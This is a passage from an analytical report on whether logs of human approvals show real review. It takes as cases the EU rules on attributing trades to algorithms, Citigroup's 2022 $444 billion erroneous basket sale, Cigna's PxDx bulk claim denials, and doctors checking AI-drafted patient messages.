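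### Records of the people behind an algorithm

In the fully automated purchase, nobody saw the order before it went out, but people had decided to put SIGNAL-7 and EXEC-12 into service. Under RTS 6, someone designated by senior management must authorise the deployment or substantial update of a trading algorithm that leads to order execution. The firm must also record each material change to its trading software, including when it happened, what changed, who made the change and who approved it.

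These records can supply part of what the transaction report leaves out. An investigator who knows that SIGNAL-7 bought the shares at 11:04 on 9 June can look up the last change before that time and find who programmed and approved it. But the approval is a sign-off on the software and raises the same doubts as any other sign-off. RTS 6 requires a designated person to review a material change before it takes effect, as thoroughly as the size of the change warrants, but it doesn't specify a record of what the reviewer examined.

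A trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk control function must also monitor its activity in real time. The firm's systems must produce alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. If a trader watches EXEC-12 all day and has no reason to intervene, the records of individual trades may not show that monitoring.

RTS 6 has lighter rules for some algorithms that only propose trades. If Moreau had to enter SIGNAL-7's suggestions by hand, with no automated execution, the requirements for prior testing and authorisation would not apply to it. The European Commission bases this exemption on the algorithm's potential impact on the market, which is smaller when a person has to carry out each order. That reasoning is sound if Moreau considers the suggestions, but if she copies them into the order screen without thinking, the algorithm has nearly the same influence as an automated one,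 and the firm may have fewer records of who decided to use it.

Article 12 of RTS 6 comes closer to recording both participants. A firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders in an emergency, so it must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order it has sent. An investigator could ask for this information and might learn that both SIGNAL-7 and Moreau were behind an order for which field 57 lists only one. But the article is about cancelling orders quickly, and it doesn't set how long firms must keep this information.

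RTS 6 also requires more than one person to override a firm's automatic block on an order. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated individual must authorise it, and firms may do this only in exceptional circumstances. The rule does not cover warnings that a trader can dismiss alone, such as the 711 that a Citigroup trader overrode in 2022.

Firms don't always keep good records of who is responsible for each algorithm. An August 2025 review of algorithmic trading controls by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found inventories of algorithms that did not list who had approval to operate them. A regulator who looked up the code from field 57 in such an inventory would find the algorithm but would then have to ask the firm who was in charge of it.

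### Measuring the algorithmic share of trading

Regulators could in principle use millions of these codes to measure how much algorithms decide in trading. Before the reports began, an outside contributor to Finextra, a financial technology site, forecast in a blog post that regulators would receive far more algorithm codes than traders' identifiers. The contributor reasoned that hardly any trader works without some automated help, such as an order that starts after a delay or reveals only part of its size to the market. The post warned that the resulting statistics would mean only that people were using the tools available to them, not that machines had taken over.

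The forecast is more plausible for field 59 than for field 57, because a tool that delays an order doesn't choose which share to trade. Even for field 59, using such a tool doesn't automatically make the algorithm primarily responsible.

Suppose a firm makes 1,000 trades on its own account. A person decides and executes 100 of them, and a person decides another 300 that an algorithm executes. For 400 more, a person approves a trading signal, and the remaining 200 are fully automated.

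| Measure | Trades with an algorithm's code | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|
| Field 57, if the firm names the approver | 200 | 20% |
| Field 57, if the firm names whoever selected the share | 600 | 60% |
| Field 59 | 900 | 90% |

All three percentages describe the same trades. A study that reported only the last could suggest that people decided very little, even though Moreau and her colleagues chose or approved 80% of the purchases. A rise from 20% to 60% could also mean that the firm rewrote its criteria while everyone traded as before.

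Counting reports also overstates the role of execution algorithms, because they split orders into many trades. If Moreau buys 10,000 shares by hand in one trade and EXEC-12 buys another 10,000 in 40 trades, the algorithm accounts for 40 of the 41 reports, or 98%, but only half the shares. Measuring by value would avoid this.

The Finextra post also predicted that close to 100% of equity trades would carry a separate algorithmic flag in market data, if one algorithmic order were enough to flag a trade. Every trade has two sides, so such a rule inflates the figure. If 70% of orders were algorithmic, and the two sides of each trade were independent, the share of trades with at least one algorithmic order would be

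$$1 - (1 - 0.7)^2 = 0.91$$

or 91%. To estimate how much algorithms decide, a researcher would do better to use field 57, weight the trades by value, exclude those in which the client decided, and ask each firm for its criteria. The answer would then cover only trading in which firms make the investment decisions, and would still count every approved signal as entirely human or entirely algorithmic.

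### Reform and the 2017 rules

ESMA consulted on changes to RTS 22 and RTS 24 in October 2024. One proposal would have added `NORE` to the description of field 59, because the code appears in ESMA's guidelines but not among the values listed in RTS 22. ESMA's *Final Report On RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (June 2025) records no comments on that proposal. ESMA then decided not to propose changes to either standard, to reduce the burden on firms while it carried out a wider review of financial reporting. It sent no draft to the Commission, so the 2017 texts continue to apply.

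The UK kept this article unchanged in wording after leaving the EU. It appears in the FCA's handbook as Article 8, *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, and includes the rule that when several people make a decision, the firm uses its own criteria to choose which one to name.

ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026), which concluded the wider review, recommends a single framework under which firms would report each transaction once, rather than separately under several overlapping laws. In the meantime, ESMA wants national regulators to give lower priority to checking a short list of optional fields, such as the type of an option and the short-selling indicator. Fields 57 and 59 are not on the list. Their absence is only weak evidence that regulators find them useful, because the list covers only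 optional fields and firms must fill in field 59 on every report.

If lawmakers agree on the necessary changes by mid-2028, ESMA expects to finish the new reporting template by mid-2029 and to have the system running towards the second half of 2031. It has not yet considered which data the template will contain, so there is still time to provide for decisions that a person and an algorithm share. Adding a second code to every report would be hard to reconcile with the aim of cutting firms' costs. It would be cheaper to have each firm file its criteria for primary responsibility with the regulator and update the filing when the criteria change. The regulator could then tell whether Moreau's code identifies the person who selected the share or the person who approved the order.

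## Citigroup's 711 trading warnings and the click that overrode them

On 2 May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but instead created a basket, a group of orders entered together, to sell $444 billion. The trader, who worked for Citigroup Global Markets Limited (CGML), part of the US bank Citigroup, clicked three times to approve the orders before they were sent. Two UK regulators later published detailed accounts of what was on the screen at each click, which a transaction report would not contain.

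### How $58 million became $444 billion

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to hedge part of the risk CGML had taken on in a deal involving futures on a world share index. A spreadsheet tool for building baskets was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the basket directly into PTE, the desk's order system.

PTE accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each worth about $7,684, and PTE created 349 orders across 13 countries.

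The trader checked the size of the basket. One field normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index's price, but the price feed had failed that morning, so PTE used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

This check could not have caught the mistake, because the field repeated the number in the units field with a minus sign. It might also have made a correct entry look wrong. A $58 million basket is about 7,500 units, and if PTE had multiplied those by −1 too, the field would have shown about −7,500. A log entry stating that the trader had checked the basket's value would have been true even though the check was worthless.

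At 08:56, PTE displayed a box listing 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The warnings came from two kinds of control. A hard block cancels an order that exceeds a limit, and the trader can't override it. A soft block holds an order back until the trader overrides the warning. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK regulator responsible for the soundness of banks and large investment firms, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks. The other 646 were soft.

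The trader chose "Override soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all". The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final box then showed the number of remaining orders (291) and their total value (about $196 billion), and the trader clicked "OK".

CitiSmart, the firm's algorithmic trading system, rejected seven of these orders. The other 284, worth $189 billion, went to an algorithm designed to sell them in small portions over the rest of the day. While it was selling, further controls suspended 242 of them.

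At 09:07 the trader checked a separate screen that measured the desk's risk. It should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if share prices rose. Instead it showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, growing quickly and concentrated in European shares. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. CGML lost $48 million, and an index of European shares briefly fell to just over 4% below its previous close.

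### Three approvals and two codes

The regulators have not published CGML's logs. From their accounts, a log of the trader's actions would probably contain these three approvals:

| Click | What was on the screen | What the click alone might suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "Execute", after 08:54 | −58,000,000 in the field the trader checked, and the correct total elsewhere | The trader had confirmed the basket's size |
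| "Override soft warnings", 08:56 | The first 18 of 711 warnings | The trader had considered the warnings and judged them unimportant |
| "OK", by 08:56:40 | 291 orders worth about $196 billion | The trader had accepted that total |

An auditor who counted approvals would find more human involvement here than in the loan example, where the clerk clicked once.

The transaction reports would probably have looked normal too. The codes CGML reported aren't in the notices, but under the rules on attribution fields it would most likely have named the trader as responsible for the investment decision and the CitiSmart algorithm for execution. Both codes would be correct, because the trader chose to sell European shares and the algorithm determined when to sell them. But nobody at CGML had decided to sell $189 billion of shares, and the codes would have been the same if the trader had typed the number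 into the right field.

The trader's three clicks would not have stopped this from counting as algorithmic trading. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that even if a trader must authorise an order before it goes to market, an algorithm has still determined parameters of the order. Some firms might argue that authorisation is more than "limited" human intervention, but ESMA's position is sensible given that three authorisations failed to stop an obvious mistake here.

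The trader may also have been hard to identify from an exchange's own records. The FCA places the trader at CGML in London. But according to Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*, the Finnish exchange's disciplinary committee placed the trader at Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG, the group's German company and the exchange's member. If the orders passed from the London company to the German one, the London trader's name might not have appeared in the exchange's record, because the trader worked outside the member firm.

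### How the FCA could tell that the trader had not reviewed the warnings

The FCA found that the trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down and reviewing all 711 messages, but it doesn't explain how it knew. The trader may have told investigators, since they must have learned from someone what number the trader had expected to see. CGML settled without disputing the findings, so no tribunal tested the evidence. Even without an admission from the trader, the published facts support the finding well.

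The click alone proves as little as the bank clerk's did. The layout of the box provides more evidence, because it displayed 18 lines at a time and let the trader override the warnings without scrolling. The trader could therefore dismiss 693 warnings that had never been on screen.

The trader is very unlikely to have read all 711 warnings. The box appeared at 08:56, and orders began to reach CitiSmart at 08:56:40. If the first time is accurate to the minute, the trader had at most 40 seconds to read the warnings and complete the final confirmation. Reading 711 lines at one a second would take almost 12 minutes.

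The trader's next actions are the strongest evidence that they had not understood the size of the basket. They let it through, were surprised by the risk screen eleven minutes later, and then tried repeatedly to cancel. Someone who meant to sell $58 million and knew the basket was thousands of times larger would have clicked "Cancel all". This inference holds only if the order was not deliberate, and both the trader's reaction and the FCA's investigation point to a mistake.

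The evidence supports the finding that the trader did not review all the warnings, but it shows less clearly how much attention the trader gave to the 18 lines visible on screen. The trader could have read several of them, blamed them on the failed price feed and carried on.

Investigators would rarely have such strong evidence about an ordinary override. If the basket had been worth $120 million, just above the $100 million soft limit for a whole basket, and the trader had meant to sell that much, overriding the warning would have been reasonable. The sale would have gone ahead without incident whether or not the trader had read the warning.

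### Keeping the screen as it was

If CGML had logged only that the trader overrode the soft warnings at 08:56, the entry would have been the same even if the warning box had shown one sentence in large type, "This basket is worth $444 billion". Overriding that message would suggest recklessness or intent, while overriding a list of 711 lines with most of them hidden suggests habit or haste. By Janssen's criterion, nobody could tell from the entry which of these happened, because it would not include what was on the screen.

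A firm that wants to use clicks as evidence of review therefore needs a record of the interface as it was at the time. For this incident, the record would include the text and order of the warnings, the number of visible lines, the button labels, and whether the software required scrolling. It would also include the later confirmation box, which gave the trader a second chance to notice the error.

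The firm has to save the values that PTE displayed, including the wrong ones. Keeping an old version of the software would not be enough. An investigator who reopened PTE with a working price feed and entered the same basket would see about $444 billion in the field that the trader had checked. The trader would then appear to have ignored that figure, although the field had shown the expected one.

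Such records can be just a few hundred lines of text and a version number for the screen layout. They take up little space and are less intrusive than a continuous video of a trader's screen.

Investigators may also arrive after a firm has changed its systems. CGML changed several of its limits between 5 and 13 May 2022, and the Prudential Regulation Authority ordered an independent review on 14 July. The changes were sensible, but anyone who tested the system in July without a record of the old settings would have seen it stop a basket it had let through in May.

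### What the regulators blamed and what Citigroup changed

Both regulators treated the trader's typing error as the start of the incident and focused on the firm's controls. The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, but the London desk had only the soft limit. A hard block based on each share's usual trading volume applied to orders sent directly to exchanges but not to those sent through CitiSmart's algorithms. Either block would have stopped the whole basket if it had applied.

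The FCA also criticised the warning box, which mixed hard and soft blocks in one list and let traders dismiss the soft ones without reading them. CitiSmart produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds, but the team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the team covering for it did not pass them on. A third team missed most of the alerts it should have received because its software filtered them out, and it first emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

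CGML had earlier signs that traders were overriding warnings too easily. In August 2020, its internal auditors found that nobody was monitoring whether overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate. That November, a trader on the same desk closed a similar box, which correctly warned that some orders had price limits. The limits slowed the trade and caused a minor loss. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader explained that the box appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. A regular count of overrides might have shown that traders were dismissing nearly every warning, although many of those dismissals may have been justified.

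The FCA fined CGML £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine covered four years of failings, including this incident. Nasdaq Helsinki fined the German company €350,000. BaFin fined the same company a further €12.975 million for inadequate controls on algorithmic trading (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024), and Banking Dive linked that fine to the same crash.

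| Control | On 2 May 2022 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block on a basket's total value | None in London | $4 billion |
| Hard block on the value of each order | $2 billion | $250 million |
| Hard block on order size relative to usual daily volume, for orders sent to CitiSmart | None | 95% |
| Price movement at which CitiSmart suspends an order | 15% | 5% |

All four changes work without anyone reading a warning, and the FCA's list doesn't mention the warning box. This was probably the right priority, since a hard block would have stopped the basket however careless the trader was. But the new limit on baskets is still almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell. A mistaken basket worth $3 billion, spread over 349 shares, would average less than $9 million an order and could pass most of the hard blocks. Stopping it would again depend largely on a person noticing the error.

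### Whether forced scrolling would have helped

Disabling the override button until the trader has scrolled to the end of the list would not ensure that the trader read the warnings, just as making a Part 11 reviewer open every page before signing would not ensure that the reviewer read the pages. At 18 lines a screen, 711 warnings fill 40 screens. A trader pressing "Page Down" twice a second would reach the end in about 20 seconds, far too fast to read them, but the log would show that every warning had been on screen.

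The trader probably didn't need to see more than the 18 visible lines of warnings. Orders in the intended basket would have averaged about $166,000, so one warning that an order exceeded $50 million should have been enough to reveal the mistake. Most of the 711 warnings were about orders that were over that limit or too large relative to usual trading volume, and the visible lines very likely included some of these.

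Scrolling to the end might even have reassured the trader. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom and gave no figure, only a message that the total could not be found because of a lack of market data. A trader who already knew that data feeds were failing could have thought this explained the whole list.

The final confirmation box is better evidence against requiring traders to scroll through the warnings. It was short and gave a total of about $196 billion, and the trader still clicked "OK".

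Some friction may still be useful, however. The FCA argues that well-designed warnings give traders time to reflect, and 40 screens of warnings might have alarmed someone used to seeing five lines. The effect would probably wear off if long lists were common. The law firm Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* suggests that the old box may have trained traders to dismiss warnings, and compulsory scrolling could train them to hold down a key to scroll through the warnings before dismissing them.

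ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block should require active input, such as entering the order's details again. If PTE had required the number of units again, the trader would probably have typed 58,000,000 and the two entries would have matched. If it had required the intended value in dollars and compared that figure with its own total, it could have stopped the basket without relying on the trader to read the warnings. The typed figure would also have recorded, before any shares were sold, how much the trader believed the basket was worth.

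## Cigna's bulk claim denials and the 1.2-second average

Doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims they refused to pay over two months in 2022, according to ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, both news organisations, based the investigation on internal company documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna says the figure is inaccurate, and patients are suing the company in two federal courts.

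### How PxDx worked

An American clinic or laboratory often treats the patient first and then sends the insurer a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis. The insurer can refuse to pay if the treatment was not "medically necessary", but in many states one of its own doctors, called a medical director, must review the claim first. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so for a cheap test, it cost Cigna less to pay the bill.

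PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", made these denials cheap:

1. Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses that justified each one.
2. Software compared the codes on each incoming claim with the list.
3. If the codes matched, Cigna paid automatically.
4. If they didn't, the software queued the claim for denial.
5. A medical director signed off on the queued claims in batches, and Cigna wrote to the patients.

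Former employees said the directors did not see patients' records. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of the letters after Cigna refused to pay $350 for his vitamin D test. A medical director had signed it, but its vague wording made him suspect that she had not looked closely at his case. According to the internal records, she denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

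### A ceiling on average attention

These figures are easier to judge as working hours.

| Denials | Time at 1.2 seconds each | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000, by all the directors in two months | 100 hours | 5,000 hours |
| 121,000, by the director who signed van Terheyden's letter, in two months | 40 hours | About 2,000 hours |
| 60,000, by the same director in one month | 20 hours | 1,000 hours |

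The 1.2 seconds is an average across directors, so her own pace may have been different. But her number of denials alone limits how long she could have spent on each claim. If she worked 160 hours that month and did nothing else, she had 9.6 seconds per claim. Giving each one a minute would have taken 1,000 hours, and a 31-day month has only 744.

The same reasoning works for any kind of review. If *T* is the total working time in the logs and *n* is the number of sign-offs, the average attention per case cannot exceed

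$$\frac{T}{n}$$

This is a ceiling because reviewers may spend some of the logged time waiting for a page to load or talking to a colleague.

The ceiling also limits how many cases could have had a longer look. Each claim that took 30 seconds used up 30 seconds of the total, so the share of claims that took at least *t* seconds can't be more than

$$\frac{T/n}{t}$$

With an average of 1.2 seconds, at most 4% of the 300,000 claims, or 12,000, could have had at least 30 seconds each, and reaching that maximum would have left no time for the other 288,000. This does not prove that nobody read a particular patient's claim. But a patient who knew nothing else about how the directors divided their time should put the chance that his claim got at least 30 seconds at 4% or less.

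### What the calculation needs

The logs must include all the review time and all the sign-offs. Missing time makes the ceiling on average review time too low, which is unfair to the reviewers, while missing sign-offs make it too high. ProPublica doesn't explain when Cigna's clock started and stopped, which matters a good deal for a figure as small as 1.2 seconds.

An investigator must also know how many cases each click covered. Suppose a system leaves these invented entries:

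```
09:00:00  user=director-4  event=BATCH_OPENED  claims=50
09:01:00  user=director-4  event=BATCH_SIGNED  outcome=DENY
```

The director had 60 seconds for 50 claims, or 1.2 seconds each. If the software copied the batch's opening and signing times into every patient's record, each record would show a claim that was open for a full minute before a doctor signed it. All 50 patients could obtain their own records and find nothing odd. A batch approval gives every case the same timestamp, whereas documents signed one after another in drug manufacturing each get their own.

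Finally, the inference assumes that the reviewers did not read the files outside the system. A drug company's reviewer, for example, might read printed drafts and then sign them all in one sitting. An organisation that says its reviewers did this should be able to produce some trace of the reading, such as requests for the files.

When these conditions hold, the ceiling can disprove a claim of individual review. Nobody can open a patient's file, read it and weigh the evidence in 1.2 seconds, so the directors can't have read most of the files. Even a ceiling of ten minutes per claim couldn't confirm that anyone reviewed the cases, because the log wouldn't show how the directors spent the time, as with the bank clerk's 48 seconds.

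### Cigna's reply

Before publication, Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect to describe PxDx as letting doctors reject claims without examining them. It did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers. After publication, Cigna listed four complaints, according to a follow-up by ProPublica. They were about whether the story had described denials of care rather than payment, whether doctors had an incentive to deny, who kept the savings, and how many claims went through PxDx, but not about the 1.2-second average.

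On a fact page about PxDx, Cigna says it uses the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it. It also says medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. A press release from Cigna (2023) presented PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster. The 94% figure may well be right, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the denials, because the automatically paid claims never reached a medical director.

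In its motion to dismiss one of the lawsuits, Cigna (2024) called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that the plaintiffs misunderstand how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary but denies that it is an "algorithm". Most programmers would call software that checks codes against a list a very simple algorithm. Whether the directors ever departed from the software's result matters more than what the software is called.

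Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case. It said that discovery, when the parties exchange evidence, would show this, but it didn't offer another figure. According to Cigna, directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

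That description could, at a stretch, fit an average of 1.2 seconds per claim. A director might spend a minute scanning the diagnosis codes for 50 unpaid vitamin D tests on one screen, looking for any that the software should have accepted. She would have to remember which codes justify the test, and Cigna says there are more than 200. This would check the software's matching, but not whether any of the 50 patients needed the test. And if the former doctor was right that 50 denials took ten seconds, the directors spent 0.2 seconds per claim, which is too little even for this check.

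Cigna's account also conflicts with that of Alan Muney, its former chief medical officer, who helped develop PxDx. In its motion, Cigna cites him to explain that the process let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. In the same ProPublica article, Muney says no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx claims.

### Reviewing a rule once

Cigna could argue that its directors did not need to examine every claim, which is a better defence than insisting that they did. Doctors could study the evidence on vitamin D tests, decide which diagnoses justify one, and publish the rule. Applying it to 60,000 claims would then be clerical work. A doctor who reread every claim would add cost and might treat identical patients differently.

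Ronald Hirsch, a physician who has reviewed medical necessity, makes a similar argument in RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*. When he received paper paychecks, he didn't assume the chief executive had personally checked the calculation. He asks whether the director who signed van Terheyden's letter had helped write the coverage policy, in which case the denial could fairly be attributed to her.

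This argument is persuasive when the rule leaves no room for judgment. If a policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, spending ten minutes on the file would not change the answer, so a fast sign-off is not evidence that the denial was wrong. The human decision took place when someone approved the list, so an investigator should ask for the records of that approval, including who took part and what medical evidence they used.

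ProPublica describes one such decision, about a test of the autonomic nervous system. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for the test without reviewing any of them. It added the test to the PxDx list after a company presentation estimated that doing so would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. The passages ProPublica quotes are about money and customers' reactions. If the rest of the presentation was similar, it would be poor evidence that doctors had reviewed the rule.

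The defence is weaker where facts outside the codes can change the answer. Cigna's filing implies that they sometimes can, because Cigna wrote that medical directors would overturn a denial on appeal if new information established that the test was necessary. But according to ProPublica, Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so nobody would look at that information for the other 95%.

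Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Hirsch objects that this reviewer relied on the test's result, which nobody had when van Terheyden's doctor ordered it. His objection is fair, so the reversal is weak evidence that the original denial was wrong, and it doesn't show how long the first director spent on the claim.

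Hirsch's paycheck comparison also depends on what the company promised. An employee's contract sets the salary but doesn't promise that the chief executive will calculate it. The patients suing Cigna say their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director.

### What the court has decided

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, six patients sued over denials they attributed to PxDx. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (March 2025). When deciding a motion to dismiss, a judge generally accepts the complaint's factual allegations as true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law.

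Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because doctors were the ones using PxDx to deny claims. Judge Dale Drozd held that the plans' wording did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", even with the greatest possible deference to Cigna's interpretation. The patients could therefore claim that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans according to their terms.

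The plaintiffs could also rely on a California law that allows only a licensed physician, or another competent health professional, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Here Drozd used the 1.2-second average, reasoning that doctors who spent so little time on each request could not even oversee the algorithm. He took the figure from the complaint, which drew on ProPublica's article, and made no finding that it was accurate.

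| Question | ProPublica's sources or the plaintiffs | Cigna | The court in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did directors examine each denied claim? | No, they signed in batches without opening files | Yes, they checked the codes, the policy and basic information | No finding |
| How long did each denial take? | 1.2 seconds on average | That figure is inaccurate | No finding |
| Is a director's sign-off on the software's result enough under the plans? | No | Yes | No |
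| Did PxDx handle all six plaintiffs' claims? | Yes | Not for three of them | Not for three of them |

The ruling doesn't directly address a director who helped write the rule and then applied it in bulk, so Cigna could still argue that such a director had made the decision in advance. It would then need to show that the directors who signed had helped write the rules, or that the plans allowed one director to decide and another to sign.

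Drozd dismissed the patients' separate claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that covered their treatments. A denial can be the right result even if it breaches a promise about who decides.

The judge relied on Cigna's own records to decide which patients could bring claims about PxDx. Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that three of the plaintiffs had no such letters. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often hid its use of PxDx but offered no evidence, so the judge dismissed the three patients' claims about the process. His conclusion was reasonable on that evidence, but a missing letter rules out PxDx only if the system always sends one, and the patients had no records of their own to check whether it does.

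According to the complaint, a 2016 denial letter to Randall Rentsch, another plaintiff, had mentioned PxDx, so the judge ruled that he had sued too late under California's unfair competition law. His claim about the plan's terms survived because receiving a letter doesn't prove that he actually knew how Cigna was handling his insurance claims. A month later, Cigna denied in its answer that it had sent him a letter about the treatment on or around the date in the complaint.

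### Who could see the pattern

The figures became public because journalists saw internal documents, not because of any record-keeping duty. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared PxDx cases. A company that didn't measure its doctors' speed might have had no such records to leak. Van Terheyden's own file would have shown him one signature, but not the tens of thousands of others from the same month. An applicant in the EU who obtained only his own data would have the same problem.

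After the article appeared, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked Cigna for the number of PxDx denials by each medical director and for the rates of appeal and reversal. The denial counts would be enough to calculate a rough upper limit on each doctor's average time per denial, as with the 60,000 denials above.

The lawsuits may produce better evidence. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The case shares witnesses with *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar Connecticut case that began in November 2023. Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) reports that Cigna also sought to have *Snyder* dismissed, again arguing that the suit rested on a misleading article.

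Under the schedule the parties proposed in *Kisting-Leung*, the plaintiffs' brief on class certification was due on 29 October 2026, and Cigna's opposition is due on 11 January 2027. Certification would let the remaining plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. They argue that Cigna treated all the claims alike, while Cigna says the reasons for denial varied by claim. The ceiling on average review time fits the plaintiffs' argument because it is calculated from the total and applies to all the denials together. Cigna's defence that doctors reviewed each rule once could also help the plaintiffs, because Cigna would be conceding that it applied one process to thousands of patients.

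To test the 1.2-second average, the parties would need the size of each batch, the times when directors opened and signed it, and records showing whether they read the claims anywhere else. A count of the claims that directors removed from batches and paid would also help. If one director signed 60,000 denials in a month and never removed a claim, Cigna would find it hard to argue that she was looking for mistakes.

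## Whether reading times, edits and planted errors reveal real review

Cigna's logs could show that nobody had time to read most of its denied claims. To find out whether a log can also confirm that someone did review a case, researchers have to compare what the log records with what the reviewer noticed. Biro and colleagues did something close to this in a 2025 simulation with 20 primary-care doctors, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Each doctor checked 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and could edit them before "sending".

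Four of the AI's drafts contained serious errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

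### Edits that left the error in

These percentages also show that an edit is weak evidence of real review. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error and at most 9 sent the draft unchanged, so at least 4 must have edited the draft and left the error in it.

The reply about the sick child is a clearer case, because between 11 and 13 doctors edited it but only five flagged the missed diagnosis. A log that recorded only "draft modified" would make all of them look like careful reviewers, although more than half had changed something else.

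The size of an edit is also a poor guide to how carefully someone reviewed a draft. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, researchers commonly use "edit distance", the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the final message. By this measure, correcting a medicine's name might count as a one-letter edit, far smaller than a twenty-letter change to make the greeting friendlier.

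The reviewer's own words are better evidence. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a draft that told a patient with elbow pain that an x-ray might be necessary. The doctor replied that an x-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury such as a fall, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first. That reply would be hard to write without reading the patient's message and thinking about it.

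The software in that study also added a default line to patients stating that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named doctor. A doctor who sent a draft unchanged would apparently have sent this line too, unless she deleted it. The line makes the same kind of claim as a Part 11 signature marked "review", but the doctor didn't have to write or choose it.

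Someone who read a draft carefully could still send it unchanged, since 14 of the 18 drafts in the simulation had no serious error. In live use, unedited drafts seem to be rarer. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which clinicians used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. But in one period of that study, they used only 17.5% of drafts at all. If the 2.6% is a share of all drafts, about 15% of the drafts they used went out almost as the AI wrote them.

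### What recorded reading time measures

Recorded reading time is how long a case was open on a reviewer's screen, according to the log. Tai-Seale and colleagues calculated it for 10,679 replies by 122 doctors at UC San Diego Health. They measured from when the doctor last selected the patient's message until the doctor clicked to begin a reply, either from the AI's draft or from a blank page.

Access to drafts raised recorded reading time by about 22%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 41%. Writing time did not change significantly. Among the doctors who received the drafts first, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds.

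Five extra seconds is not enough to read a typical draft. The draft about the elbow had 103 words, which takes about 26 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. But the doctors may still have read the drafts. Some messages had no draft, and if a doctor clicked "start with draft" before reading it, the log counted the reading time as writing.

Garcia, Ma and colleagues' Stanford study, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (2024), used a similar definition for 162 clinicians and found no significant change in reading time. When a draft was available, clinicians started from it 20% of the time on average. The study excluded reading times above 3,000 seconds (50 minutes), which made up 1.23% of the readings.

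That filter would not catch a message left open during a 40-minute lunch. Suppose a doctor reads 99 messages for 20 seconds each and leaves one open for 40 minutes. Her average is 44 seconds, more than double the time she spent on any message she read. The median is still 20 seconds, so it is a safer figure for a department, but neither figure shows which message was open during lunch.

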